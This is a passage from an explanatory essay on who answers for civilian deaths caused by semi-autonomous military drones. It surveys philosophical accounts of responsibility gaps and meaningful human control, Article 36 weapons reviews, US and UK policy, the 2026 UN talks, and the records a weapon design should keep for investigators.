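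The reply doesn't cover a commander who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. For such cases, Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss a proposal that a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, and that the armed forces shouldn't use it if no officer is willing. This would give senior officers a strong reason to ask questions. But as with the advance directives described earlier, signing doesn't help anyone foresee an accident. The officer would have a duty to explain the attack, and might lose his job over it, without deserving blame.

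Sometimes the designers are in a better position to prevent harm. Royakkers and Olsthoorn mention a robotic gun that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring 14. They favour making manufacturers legally liable for such failures, since manufacturers know their products best and are best able to fix them. In practice, they say, armed forces rarely hold designers responsible for accidents caused by poor design.

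Sparrow thinks that manufacturers can pass responsibility to the buyer by disclosing a weapon's limitations. Royakkers and Olsthoorn reply that one could equally blame manufacturers for supplying a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers. A manufacturer should also get credit for a warning only if someone could use it. A commander can't act on "may misidentify targets", but if he knows that the software mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 20, he can decide to keep the drone away from busy roads.

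*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) treats the use of such systems as a kind of delegation. In one example, a missile destroys a terrorist group's weapons factory without killing anyone, but debris unexpectedly contaminates a nearby village's only clean water and endangers 100 people. Porter attributes the harm both to the people who used the missile and to those who designed and approved it, because they all took part in the decision to delegate. On this view, they have to answer for the harm even if nobody could have predicted it. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they were negligent, whether they considered moral values as well as probabilities, and whether their purpose justified the risk.

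### Harm that is nobody's fault

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that we should think about autonomous weapons much as we think about bridges. If engineers build a bridge to a high enough standard and it collapses in a freak storm, most people accept that nobody may be to blame. They hold that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and that states have a duty to regulate their design and manufacture accordingly.

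Counting deaths isn't enough to establish fairness. Suppose 1,000 attacks by crewed aircraft would wrongly kill 20 civilians, and five airmen would die carrying them out. The same attacks by drones would kill 22 civilians and no airmen. The drones reduce total deaths from 25 to 22 but increase the risk to civilians by a tenth. This would be hard to defend, because soldiers are supposed to accept some danger to spare civilians. If the drones killed only ten civilians, the case for them would be much stronger, even if nobody was to blame for any of the ten deaths.

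Simpson and Müller's view seems right for weapons that make civilians safer, provided that the figures are reported honestly. On their view, there may be no one to blame for a particular death, but whoever decided that ten deaths in 1,000 attacks was acceptable should be able to explain why.

Leveringhaus questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it. Some philosophers hold that whether killing is permissible depends mainly on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, as he may have by posing an unjust threat. On that view, killing an enemy soldier could be permissible even if nobody was responsible for it. This may weaken Sparrow's argument as it applies to soldiers, but not as it applies to the family in the market, who threatened nobody.

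Leveringhaus concludes that the responsibility gap argument fails to show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant. He thinks its concern for respecting the people killed is worth keeping, but that a more practical problem is that using unpredictable weapons can be reckless. Trust in precision weapons may already have encouraged armed forces to attack in crowded places. He accepts that using an unpredictable weapon might not be reckless somewhere extremely remote, but most recent wars have been fought among civilians. A commander should therefore not treat a drone's accuracy as permission to use it on a busier road.

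### Several people at once

Most attacks involve several people, and Miller thinks they can be responsible together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts conclude that he is a terrorist, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each acts intentionally towards a shared end, so each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The analysts can't excuse themselves by saying they only looked at pictures, nor can the operator by saying she only followed orders.

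Miller also distinguishes between responsibility before an event and responsibility after it. If it is an analyst's job to check who the man is and she doesn't, she is responsible afterwards for that failure. Armed forces can therefore prevent some gaps in responsibility by creating duties in advance. If nobody has to find out whether the drone's software can confuse two identical pickups, a defence ministry can make it somebody's job. Similarly, Miller holds a crew responsible for failing to override a weapon that selects its own targets when it could and should have done so.

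He is also open to holding a unit or institution criminally liable, with heavier punishments for commanders than for their subordinates. This could help when many people each made a small mistake, none serious enough to justify a trial.

Joint responsibility is harder to establish when the attack goes wrong. The crew in Miller's example wanted to kill the man only if they knew he was laying a bomb. If he was a farmer repairing a ditch, they didn't achieve their shared end, and the case against them depends on who was careless. The engineer who wrote the drone's tracking software years earlier had even less to do with their plan. Miller would include designers and manufacturers who knew about a danger, but it can be very difficult to work out how much each person contributed, which Royakkers and Olsthoorn call the problem of many hands. Miller's account gives investigators a good reason to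 look beyond the operator, but it doesn't help them much in comparing her fault with the engineer's.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

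- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly blame or praise her for its effects.

A system can give the right answers without meeting the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. It was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that is supposed to protect children has to respond differently depending on whether children are present.

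Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time. Suppose they film 100 roadside scenes with children, then film the same scenes without them. If the software refuses to attack in 95 of the scenes with children and 90 of the scenes without them, the children may have changed the result in only five. The software could be responding to parked cars or the shade of a tree instead.

For machine ethics, tracking means that a rule should respond to the reason for having it. The cemetery rule in Arkin's prototype falls short because it depends on the map rather than on whether mourners are present. For transfer of control, tracking means that the drone should prompt the operator for a decision when something morally important changes, and should stop when the operator orders it to.

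Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond at times to the reasons of other people, such as designers or lawmakers, instead of its operator's. So the drone could still meet the tracking condition after the link fails if the commander's limits covered everything important in the next 20 seconds. It would not meet the condition if it followed the vehicle into a market that nobody wanted it to enter.

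The tracing condition lets us consider earlier decisions when we assign blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is to blame because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. A commander who launches a drone where he knows the link will fail is in a similar position.

The same person must understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for it. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limitations but assume that commanders will deal with them. The commanders accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate what it can do because they were poorly trained. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, there is then a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

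This condition is demanding for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can follow the law in that particular place, whether anyone can deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. For machine ethics, a reviewer should therefore look for a named person who knows what the software will miss as well as what it will block. For transfer of control, the person who receives a decision must understand the weapon well enough to make it, and someone must knowingly accept responsibility for each default action.

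Neither condition guarantees that people will use a weapon well. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both, because the weapon does what he wants and he understands what he is doing, but in that case he is clearly to blame for the attack.

### Keeping responsibility in line with ability

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can aim for, using automated cars and hiring software as examples. First, the system should have explicit moral as well as technical limits on where it operates. Second, people and software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. The other two properties are more useful for deciding who answers for an attack.

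One of them can be written as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to do, and should have authority only over what she is able to do. The operator therefore isn't responsible for failing to stop the attack in the drone's last 20 seconds, because she can no longer call it off, even if she still has the authority to.

If responsibility depends on a person's ability to prevent an attack, a defence ministry could abuse the rule by making sure that nobody had enough ability to be responsible. The rule should therefore work mainly as a requirement on the ministry. A ministry that wants the operator to answer for attacks near markets has to give her a picture of the market and enough time to look at it. The rule also has to take into account earlier opportunities to prevent the harm. Otherwise it would excuse a drunk driver who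 was too impaired to avoid a crash but could have chosen not to drive.

The other property is a clear link between what the system does and what people decided. Someone who makes a morally important decision, such as setting the certainty required before the software permits an attack, should realise at the time that it is morally important. After an attack, investigators should be able to find that decision easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a record of all the relevant decisions about design, use and policy, and acknowledge that this may be stricter than what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked for.

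The stricter version seems worth the extra effort for a weapon. If the drone's log records only what the operator pressed, investigators will find her name after every accident but may never learn who chose the default action.

### The operator as scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of operator a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an accident in a complicated automated system can take the blame, even if she had little control, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it. The Army board that blamed a Patriot officer for failing to stop a missile may have treated the officer this way, since the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

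Semi-autonomous weapons are especially prone to this problem because, by definition, an operator selects the target. Investigators may also forget how little time she had, since they can freeze the video and find a bystander she had only four seconds to notice.

Investigators might be able to judge whether an operator was careless by showing the same recording at normal speed to 20 other trained operators who don't know what happened next. If 14 of them also approve the attack, the main problem is probably the display, the training or the pace of work, and replacing the operator is unlikely to prevent the next accident. If only one does, the operator was probably careless.

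An operator may also feel too little responsibility. Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss the worry that software that gives ethical advice could become what Mary Cummings calls a "moral buffer", letting operators tell themselves that the machine made the decision. The operator of a badly designed weapon could therefore feel no responsibility for an attack even though the ministry holds her fully responsible.

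Neither the idea of a crumple zone nor a low score on the measure described in the previous section should excuse real carelessness.

### A careless attack that is not a crime

On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours. They believed its driver was preparing to attack the airport, and they killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children, in a drone strike. The driver worked for an American aid organisation. A Pentagon review found several errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

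Such a strike can go unpunished partly because war crimes usually require intent. The International Criminal Court can convict a person of attacking civilians only if that person meant to attack civilians. An operator who carelessly mistakes farmers for a mortar crew lacks that intent, because she means to attack soldiers. For the crime of causing excessive harm, the attacker must have known, not just had reason to know, that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive.

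The law is less settled for people who knowingly take an unjustified risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime, but the International Criminal Court's general rule on intent seems stricter. This matters for commanders who send unpredictable weapons into crowded places, because Leveringhaus would accuse them of recklessness.

Military commanders can also be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think this doctrine of command responsibility will usually cover the use of armed robots. That seems too optimistic as a matter of criminal law, because the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A drone can't commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake hasn't committed one, so a prosecutor would usually have to show that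 the commander's own decision was criminal.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a government rule declaring the commander always guilty may be unfair if he lacked the relevant control, and difficult to enforce in court. Many countries' military laws offer a better option, since they let the armed forces punish negligence or neglect of duty without calling it a war crime. But this works only if the armed forces are willing to investigate their own people, including those who approved the weapon.

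### What the state owes

If a state's armed forces break international law, the state must stop the breach and make reparation, even if no individual is guilty. The state is normally responsible even when soldiers exceed their orders, and it can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software in a weapon its forces chose to use. Leveringhaus gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States compensated the people affected, though Bales had acted outside the chain of command.

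A state is responsible for an attack only if the attack breached the law. If the attack was otherwise lawful and the expected harm to civilians wasn't excessive, the state may owe nothing under these rules to the relatives of those killed. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a breach.

States sometimes pay without admitting that they broke the law. After the Kabul strike, the United States offered condolence payments to the relatives. Such payments can help a family, but they don't show that anyone has accepted responsibility, and they don't explain why the drone followed the car. Sparrow thinks relatives have a right to know what happened. A state should therefore investigate and publish what it can, even if it prosecutes nobody.

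### More than compliance

Even a complete legal investigation may miss ethical failings. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that work on responsible military AI concentrates on whether systems comply with the law. She considers this work important but points out that lawful actions aren't always ethical. She worries that reducing responsibility to compliance could leave the word with little moral content.

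Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. She sees it as a relationship between people, in which those who use force have to treat the people affected as humans rather than data points. She would rather ask whether current military choices are leading to a more violent future than ask what would make a weapon comply with the law.

This is a fair criticism of a reviewer who completes the checklist without ever thinking about the people on the road. But giving up the checklist would be a mistake, because a ministry can easily say that it takes responsibility seriously, and outsiders need something they can check. Schwarz's idea of a relationship also suggests asking who would explain the deaths to the relatives if the drone killed a family, and what that person could honestly tell them. The design isn't ready if the only true answer is "the software chose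 to continue, and we don't know who set it up that way".

### Four ways to kill the wrong people

The drone could kill civilians in several ways, and different people would have to answer for each:

| What happened | Who decided | Who could have known | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator marked a farmer's pickup by mistake | Operator | Operator, if the picture was clear and she had time | Operator if she was careless, otherwise whoever gave her bad information |
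| The tracking software switched to another pickup | Nobody chose this vehicle, but designers let the software switch | Designers and testers, and the commander if they told him | Designers and whoever approved the weapon, and perhaps the commander |
| The link failed and the drone continued into a market | Whoever set or confirmed the default action | Commander, if he knew about the market and the poor link | Commander, and the designers if they hid the default |
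| The operator overrode a refusal and hit an ambulance | Operator and the superior who authorised it | Both, because the software had warned them | Both, and perhaps the designers if false warnings were common |

When the operator attacks the wrong vehicle, the case is closest to an attack with an ordinary weapon. If she had two minutes and a clear view of hay bales in the back of the pickup but didn't look, she is to blame. Because she meant to attack soldiers, though, she probably hasn't committed a war crime. If intelligence officers told her that a mortar crew had just loaded the vehicle, investigators should find out why they thought so. If everyone took proper care and the farmer happened to be carrying a long metal pipe, there may be nobody to blame. The state should still explain the mistake and may owe compensation.

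In the earlier example of the switched vehicle, the operator marked a real mortar crew, but the software followed the wrong pickup out from under the bridge. She is to blame only if the display showed the switch and she had time to react. The designers could easily have foreseen this error, so they should have made the drone break off or ask her.

This version could also leave a real responsibility gap. Suppose the designers did require the drone to ask, but an obscure fault makes it switch by itself once in 10,000 passes. The chance that the fault doesn't appear in 1,000 tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Careful designers could miss it, and neither the commander nor the operator could know about it. The person who decided that 1,000 tests were enough should explain that decision, but it may have been reasonable. After the first accident, everyone who keeps using the same software knows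 about the fault.

**The lost link.** The operator isn't to blame for what happened after she lost contact, unless she marked the vehicle knowing that the link was about to fail. If the market was on the commander's map, he could have worked out that the vehicle might reach it before impact, and he should have set a tighter limit, chosen a default that would break off the attack, or not launched the drone. But if the manual described the drone as breaking off when it loses the link, and nobody told him that an update had changed this, the manufacturer would have the most to answer for, along with whoever accepted the update.

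**The overridden refusal.** The operator thought the ambulance was a truck with red paint on its door, and her superior agreed. Both knew of the warning and they acted together, so each is responsible for the deaths. If they knew it was an ambulance still protected by law, they may have committed a war crime. If they honestly believed it was a truck, intent would be harder to prove, but they could still be guilty of negligence under military law. Investigators should check how often the software had been wrong before. If five out of six refusals were mistaken, as in the earlier example, the two officers had some reason to doubt this one, and someone should have fixed the software or told them how to check.

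## Checking the design against law and state policy

A defence ministry can prevent some of these deaths by refusing a design, or attaching conditions to it, before the weapon enters service. The law of war requires most states to check the design at least once before that point.

### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The duty covers every kind of weapon, so a manufacturer can't avoid a review by showing that its drone is only semi-autonomous. It also covers imports. A buying state shouldn't simply rely on the seller's review, because the buyer may have signed different treaties and may plan to use the weapon in more crowded places.

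Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The words "in some" let them approve a weapon with conditions. Our drone may be lawful over a desert road, where 20 unsupervised seconds endanger only the people in the marked vehicle, but unlawful in a town where the commander can't limit what it hits. A reviewer could limit approval to roads at least a stated distance from any market and require the drone to break off its attack when it can no longer meet the commander's limits.

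Lawyers reviewing an ordinary bomb can leave most questions about civilians to the people who will aim it. When a weapon's software labels vehicles or determines whether an attack continues, the review has to cover some of those questions. The lawyers must then request specific tests early enough for someone to run them, such as measuring how often the software mislabels vehicles on the roads where the ministry plans to use the weapon.

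Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews or use an independent reviewer, and only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a standing procedure. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Turkey isn't a party either, and its delegate said at talks in Geneva on 4 September 2026 that each state conducts reviews only in line with its own obligations, according to an automatically generated United Nations transcript.

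### Software that changes after approval

An approval applies to the weapon that the lawyers examined. A rifle approved in 1990 is still much the same rifle, but a drone may get new software every month. If its review takes six months, the approved version is already six updates out of date. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of damaging some safety feature, independently of the others. After two years of monthly updates, the chance that at least one has caused such damage is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

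Nobody can repeat the whole review every month, so the ministry should decide in advance which changes reopen it. These should include any change to what the drone can recognise or attack, how certain it must be, its default action, or who may override it. Retraining the software that labels vehicles should also count, even if its purpose stays the same, because it may start making different mistakes, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu needn't. The manufacturer shouldn't decide whether an update reopens the review.

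Testers can check the smaller updates against a standard set of scenarios. Running the 300 scenarios mentioned earlier after every monthly update would mean 3,600 runs a year, which is manageable in simulation but not with real drones on roads. The testers would also have to keep replacing scenarios, because otherwise the manufacturer might produce software that performs well only on those 300.

The American directive on autonomy in weapons requires new testing after changes, including those that result from machine learning. If a weapon needed senior approval, senior officials must approve it again when an update changes its algorithms, targets or operating environment enough to alter the risks fundamentally.

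Newer Pentagon rules cover software in general. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes development teams accountable for code that AI writes for them and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules would help an investigator find out who accepted a change to the drone's tracking software. They don't replace a legal review, because a programmer can correctly approve code that does what the designers wanted even if what they wanted is unlawful.

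### American tests and senior approval

The directive requires weapons testing in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The controls must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, and the armed forces must provide training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can't do. These rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

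The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are designed to work as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select objects rather than people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction
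- autonomous weapons that use neither lethal nor physical force, such as jammers, against objects

The first exemption would cover our drone only if it had no autonomous mode. If it had one, the drone would need senior review even if crews never switched the mode on.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but they attract much less political attention. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and explain why. It must also report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of waivers. A semi-autonomous drone doesn't belong in the annual report and never needs a waiver. The service that wants the drone and the company that sells it both benefit from that classification, so a legislator should ask who made it and on what evidence.

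The Pentagon is still revising the directive, but American targeting doctrine has already changed. According to NDTV, the edition approved in April suggests that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. Targeting doctrine doesn't amend the directive, so a reviewer should hold a design to the 2023 rules until the revised directive appears.

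### Britain's broader policy

Article 36 binds the United Kingdom, and British military lawyers carry out the reviews. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand.

The phrase is as flexible as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive. If limits set in advance count as involvement, a drone that carries on for 20 seconds inside the commander's area could comply, and arguably one that hunts there for two hours could too. A reviewer should make the ministry specify, in minutes and square kilometres, what is appropriate for the weapon.

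The two policies differ more in what triggers extra scrutiny. The American policy requires it mainly when a weapon selects its own targets. JSP 936, a British directive of 2024 on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence and requires organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. The directive would therefore cover a semi-autonomous drone that uses AI to follow a vehicle, even if a person chose the vehicle. The British trigger seems better for weapons like our drone, whose dangers in the last 20 seconds come largely from the tracking software. But JSP 936 would be little help in reviewing a weapon that contains no AI, such as an older missile that searches for its own target.

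### What the UN group agreed in September 2026

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September, its group of governmental experts adopted a set of "elements" that could go into a future instrument. The elements are not binding, but every government present accepted them after three years of work.

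The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a few days later in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They require control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and they contain measures on responsibility and accountability. The draft that governments discussed in March had stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, a sentence that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed at the time.

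Another element is that people can understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The chair softened the wording to "can be understood" during the final week because, as he explained in a session recorded by the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), understanding is difficult to ensure. A weapon could meet that standard if one engineer at the factory understood it and no commander did. It would not meet the tracing condition described earlier, so a reviewer should ask for the name of the person who satisfies that condition.

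The chair also deleted a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things, because of problems with both "shall" and "should" as its verb. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion.

More was removed from the text on the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries also got a requirement for human review of AI-selected targets removed. Drawing on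 the same Washington Post report, 谭's article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that Russia and the United States each brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

That last requirement would have been unusually easy to check, because investigators can usually find out whether anyone looked at a target before the strike, whereas governments can argue for years about whether an operator exercised judgement. 谭 also notes that several provisions in the American directive resemble the ones that American diplomats wanted to delete. For example, the directive requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability. The Americans may have preferred to keep such rules in domestic policy, which they can change without other countries' agreement.

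States party to the First Additional Protocol must still review weapons during development. The UN text no longer mentions that stage, but the deletions don't override existing law.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's review conference met in November to decide what to do with the elements. It ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They are then to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews.

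Løvold (2026), who followed the drafting and favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most governments began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. After several retreats, the text at about two in the morning was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. Because the convention works by consensus, any single government can also block the next step.

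Russia had explained in September that it accepts that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that human control helps to ensure compliance, but that it wants each state to decide what form the control takes. It sees no convincing case for additional restrictions and thinks such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. A reviewer could ask for evidence of that last claim, which could be tested by comparing civilian deaths with and without the weapon.

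The United States also opposes an immediate mandate for binding rules. During the March talks, its delegation resisted the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care". American policy has long distinguished judgement about how, when and where to use a weapon from manual control over it, and the law of war doesn't require manual control. The distinction is reasonable for a ship's gun with ten seconds to fire. But "good faith" describes the operator's state of mind, and an operator can sincerely approve a strike without having had time to examine it.

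The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty because it thinks people struggle to predict and limit what autonomous weapons do. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. The ICRC regretted the result in November and reminded governments that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

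Austria, which also wants a treaty, argued in September that without one each country would interpret the law for itself. It added that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disagreements. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations after the September session. Anews, citing Stop Killer Robots, reported that more than 95 had spoken in favour of a treaty by the end of the November conference. The United Kingdom welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but didn't call for binding rules. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

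A reviewer therefore shouldn't expect a binding international standard for these weapons before 2028, and quite possibly not then.

### When a weapon crosses the line

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover our drone, because the operator chose its target. The physicist Mark Gubrud complained in 2015 that the American category of semi-autonomous weapons could include machines that search for and identify targets largely by themselves. The UN text is meant to limit this problem by classifying weapons according to what they can do rather than what their makers intended.

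The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Just before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record how he understood the final version. In the unofficial transcript, he stresses the words "is capable of" and explains that neither a weapon's purpose nor its primary function matters. The description covers weapons that pick their own targets from a category, but not those used when the people carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation.

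The directive and the chair's reading would sort versions of the drone roughly as follows:

| What the drone can do | American directive | UN text, as the chair reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the marked vehicle, and break off if it loses sight of it | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside |
| Attack the vehicles of one formation that the operator picked | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside |
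| Choose targets in a mode that crews keep switched off | Senior review | Probably inside |
| Lose the marked pickup and attack the closest match | Senior review if the designers intended this | Probably inside |
| Attack any vehicle of a type that the operator named | Senior review | Inside |

The fourth row shows why intention is a poor test. If the drone follows the wrong pickup out from under the bridge, the family inside dies whether or not the designers intended this, and the evidence of what they intended is in the manufacturer's files. Capability is also a difficult test, because almost any drone with a camera and a computer could select targets if someone installed different software. A workable rule would count whatever the drone can do with the software it carries, plus anything a unit in the field could switch on.

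Delegates also disagreed about timing. According to a United Nations transcript, one government objected to a draft requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. It argued that the critical judgement is complete once a person has determined the target. The last 20 seconds of our drone's flight give good reason to doubt this. But a rule covering every weapon that times its own impact would include many ordinary guided missiles, and limits on area and duration address the danger more directly.

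Under the ICRC's proposal, whether a drone may attack a target can depend on whether the drone or its operator chose it. A pickup carrying a mortar crew is a military objective because of how the enemy uses it, not by nature. The drone could attack the pickup its operator had marked, because the new rules wouldn't apply. If it lost that pickup and chose another, it would be an autonomous weapon, which the proposal would allow to attack only military objectives by nature. The attack would be prohibited even if the second pickup also carried a mortar crew.

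The reviewer should assess the most autonomous state the drone can enter, whether someone selects it or the drone enters it after losing its link. If changing a setting can turn the drone into an autonomous weapon, only someone with the authority to approve such a weapon should be able to change it, not an operator using a menu. If a lost link can do the same, nobody makes the decision at the time, so the approval has to cover that possibility before launch or the designers have to remove it.

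### What wreckage and witnesses can establish

After an attack, outsiders often can't tell whether the weapon chose its own target or its operator did. In June 2026, drones in Ukraine reportedly attacked after losing their link, but even if they did, they may not have chosen their own targets. Our drone, for example, would attack the vehicle its operator had picked even after losing its link. To establish whether an operator chose the target, investigators would need to know when the link failed, whether anyone had marked a target by then, and whether the drone hit that target or something else.

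Investigators can answer only some of this from wreckage. After a strike such as the one in Zaporizhzhia in July, fragments may identify the type of drone and show whether it carried a camera, a radio and a computer able to recognise vehicles. Such evidence shows what the drone could do, which matters for a definition based on capability, but seldom what it did. Suppose investigators believe that a third of the attacks by one type of drone happen without an operator choosing the target, and they find an image-processing chip in the debris. If every drone of that type carries the chip, finding it should not change their estimate. A surviving memory that recorded the time of the last command would be far more informative.

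Witnesses on the ground can describe how a drone moved and what was around it when it struck, but they can't tell whether it circled twice before diving because an operator was thinking or because software was searching. Operators know more, but an operator who faces punishment has a reason to say the machine chose the target, even if it didn't. If the operator's army denies using autonomous weapons, there is a reason to say a person chose it. Manufacturers also have mixed motives, because autonomy attracts some buyers and alarms others. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya has lasted for years for much the same reasons.

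If a drone hit a clinic with no fighters nearby, investigators can still document the deaths, the lack of an apparent military target and perhaps which state launched the drone. They can ask that state to explain the strike without first proving that the weapon was autonomous. But they can't say whether a careless operator, a commander or a default action was to blame unless the state kept records and releases them.

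### The records a design must keep

The deletion of "traceability" from the UN text leaves this mostly to national policy and contracts. The Pentagon instruction that MeriTalk describes requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software with AI. That would cover part of the second row below. A reviewer should require all of them:

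| Record | What it should contain | Whom it should identify |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Version examined, tests relied on, conditions of approval | The reviewer, and the official who accepted the conditions |
| Software history | Every version installed, what changed, results of new tests | Whoever approved each change and decided whether to reopen the review |
| Mission settings | Permitted targets, area, duration, certainty threshold, default action | Whoever set each one, and the commander who confirmed them |
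| Working agreement | Which tasks and objects the drone handles, and any later changes | The person who set each term |
| Marking the target | Time, the picture on the screen, the software's label, whether the operator saw it first, her reasons | The operator |
| Each transfer of control | What triggered it, and when the request was sent, received, acknowledged and answered, or expired | The person who had authority before and after |
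| Refusals and overrides | The rule, the evidence, the warnings shown | Everyone who authorised the override |
| Radio link | When it failed and returned, and the last command the drone received | The person who launched the drone knowing the state of the link |
| Result | What the drone hit, who reported it, what differed from the forecast | Whoever must investigate |

The clocks on the ground and in the drone have to agree. Suppose the ground log shows that the operator pressed "stop" at 10:42:07, and the drone's log shows that the link failed at 10:42:08. If the clocks may differ by two seconds, nobody can tell whether the order could have arrived. Investigators need to know this to decide whether to look for a fault in the drone or examine the decision to fly it there.

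The names must be those of individual people. "Operator 3" doesn't identify anyone if a whole shift shares one login, and each handover needs its own entry. Listing a company beside a default action isn't enough either, because only a person can explain why they chose it.

Someone other than the manufacturer must be able to read the records. In September, Turkey stated that nothing in the UN report should require states to share source code or training data. This need not obstruct most investigations, because investigators can learn from a readable log which setting was active and who chose it, without seeing any code. Where secrecy is a concern, the ministry can restrict access to the records, but it should still keep them.

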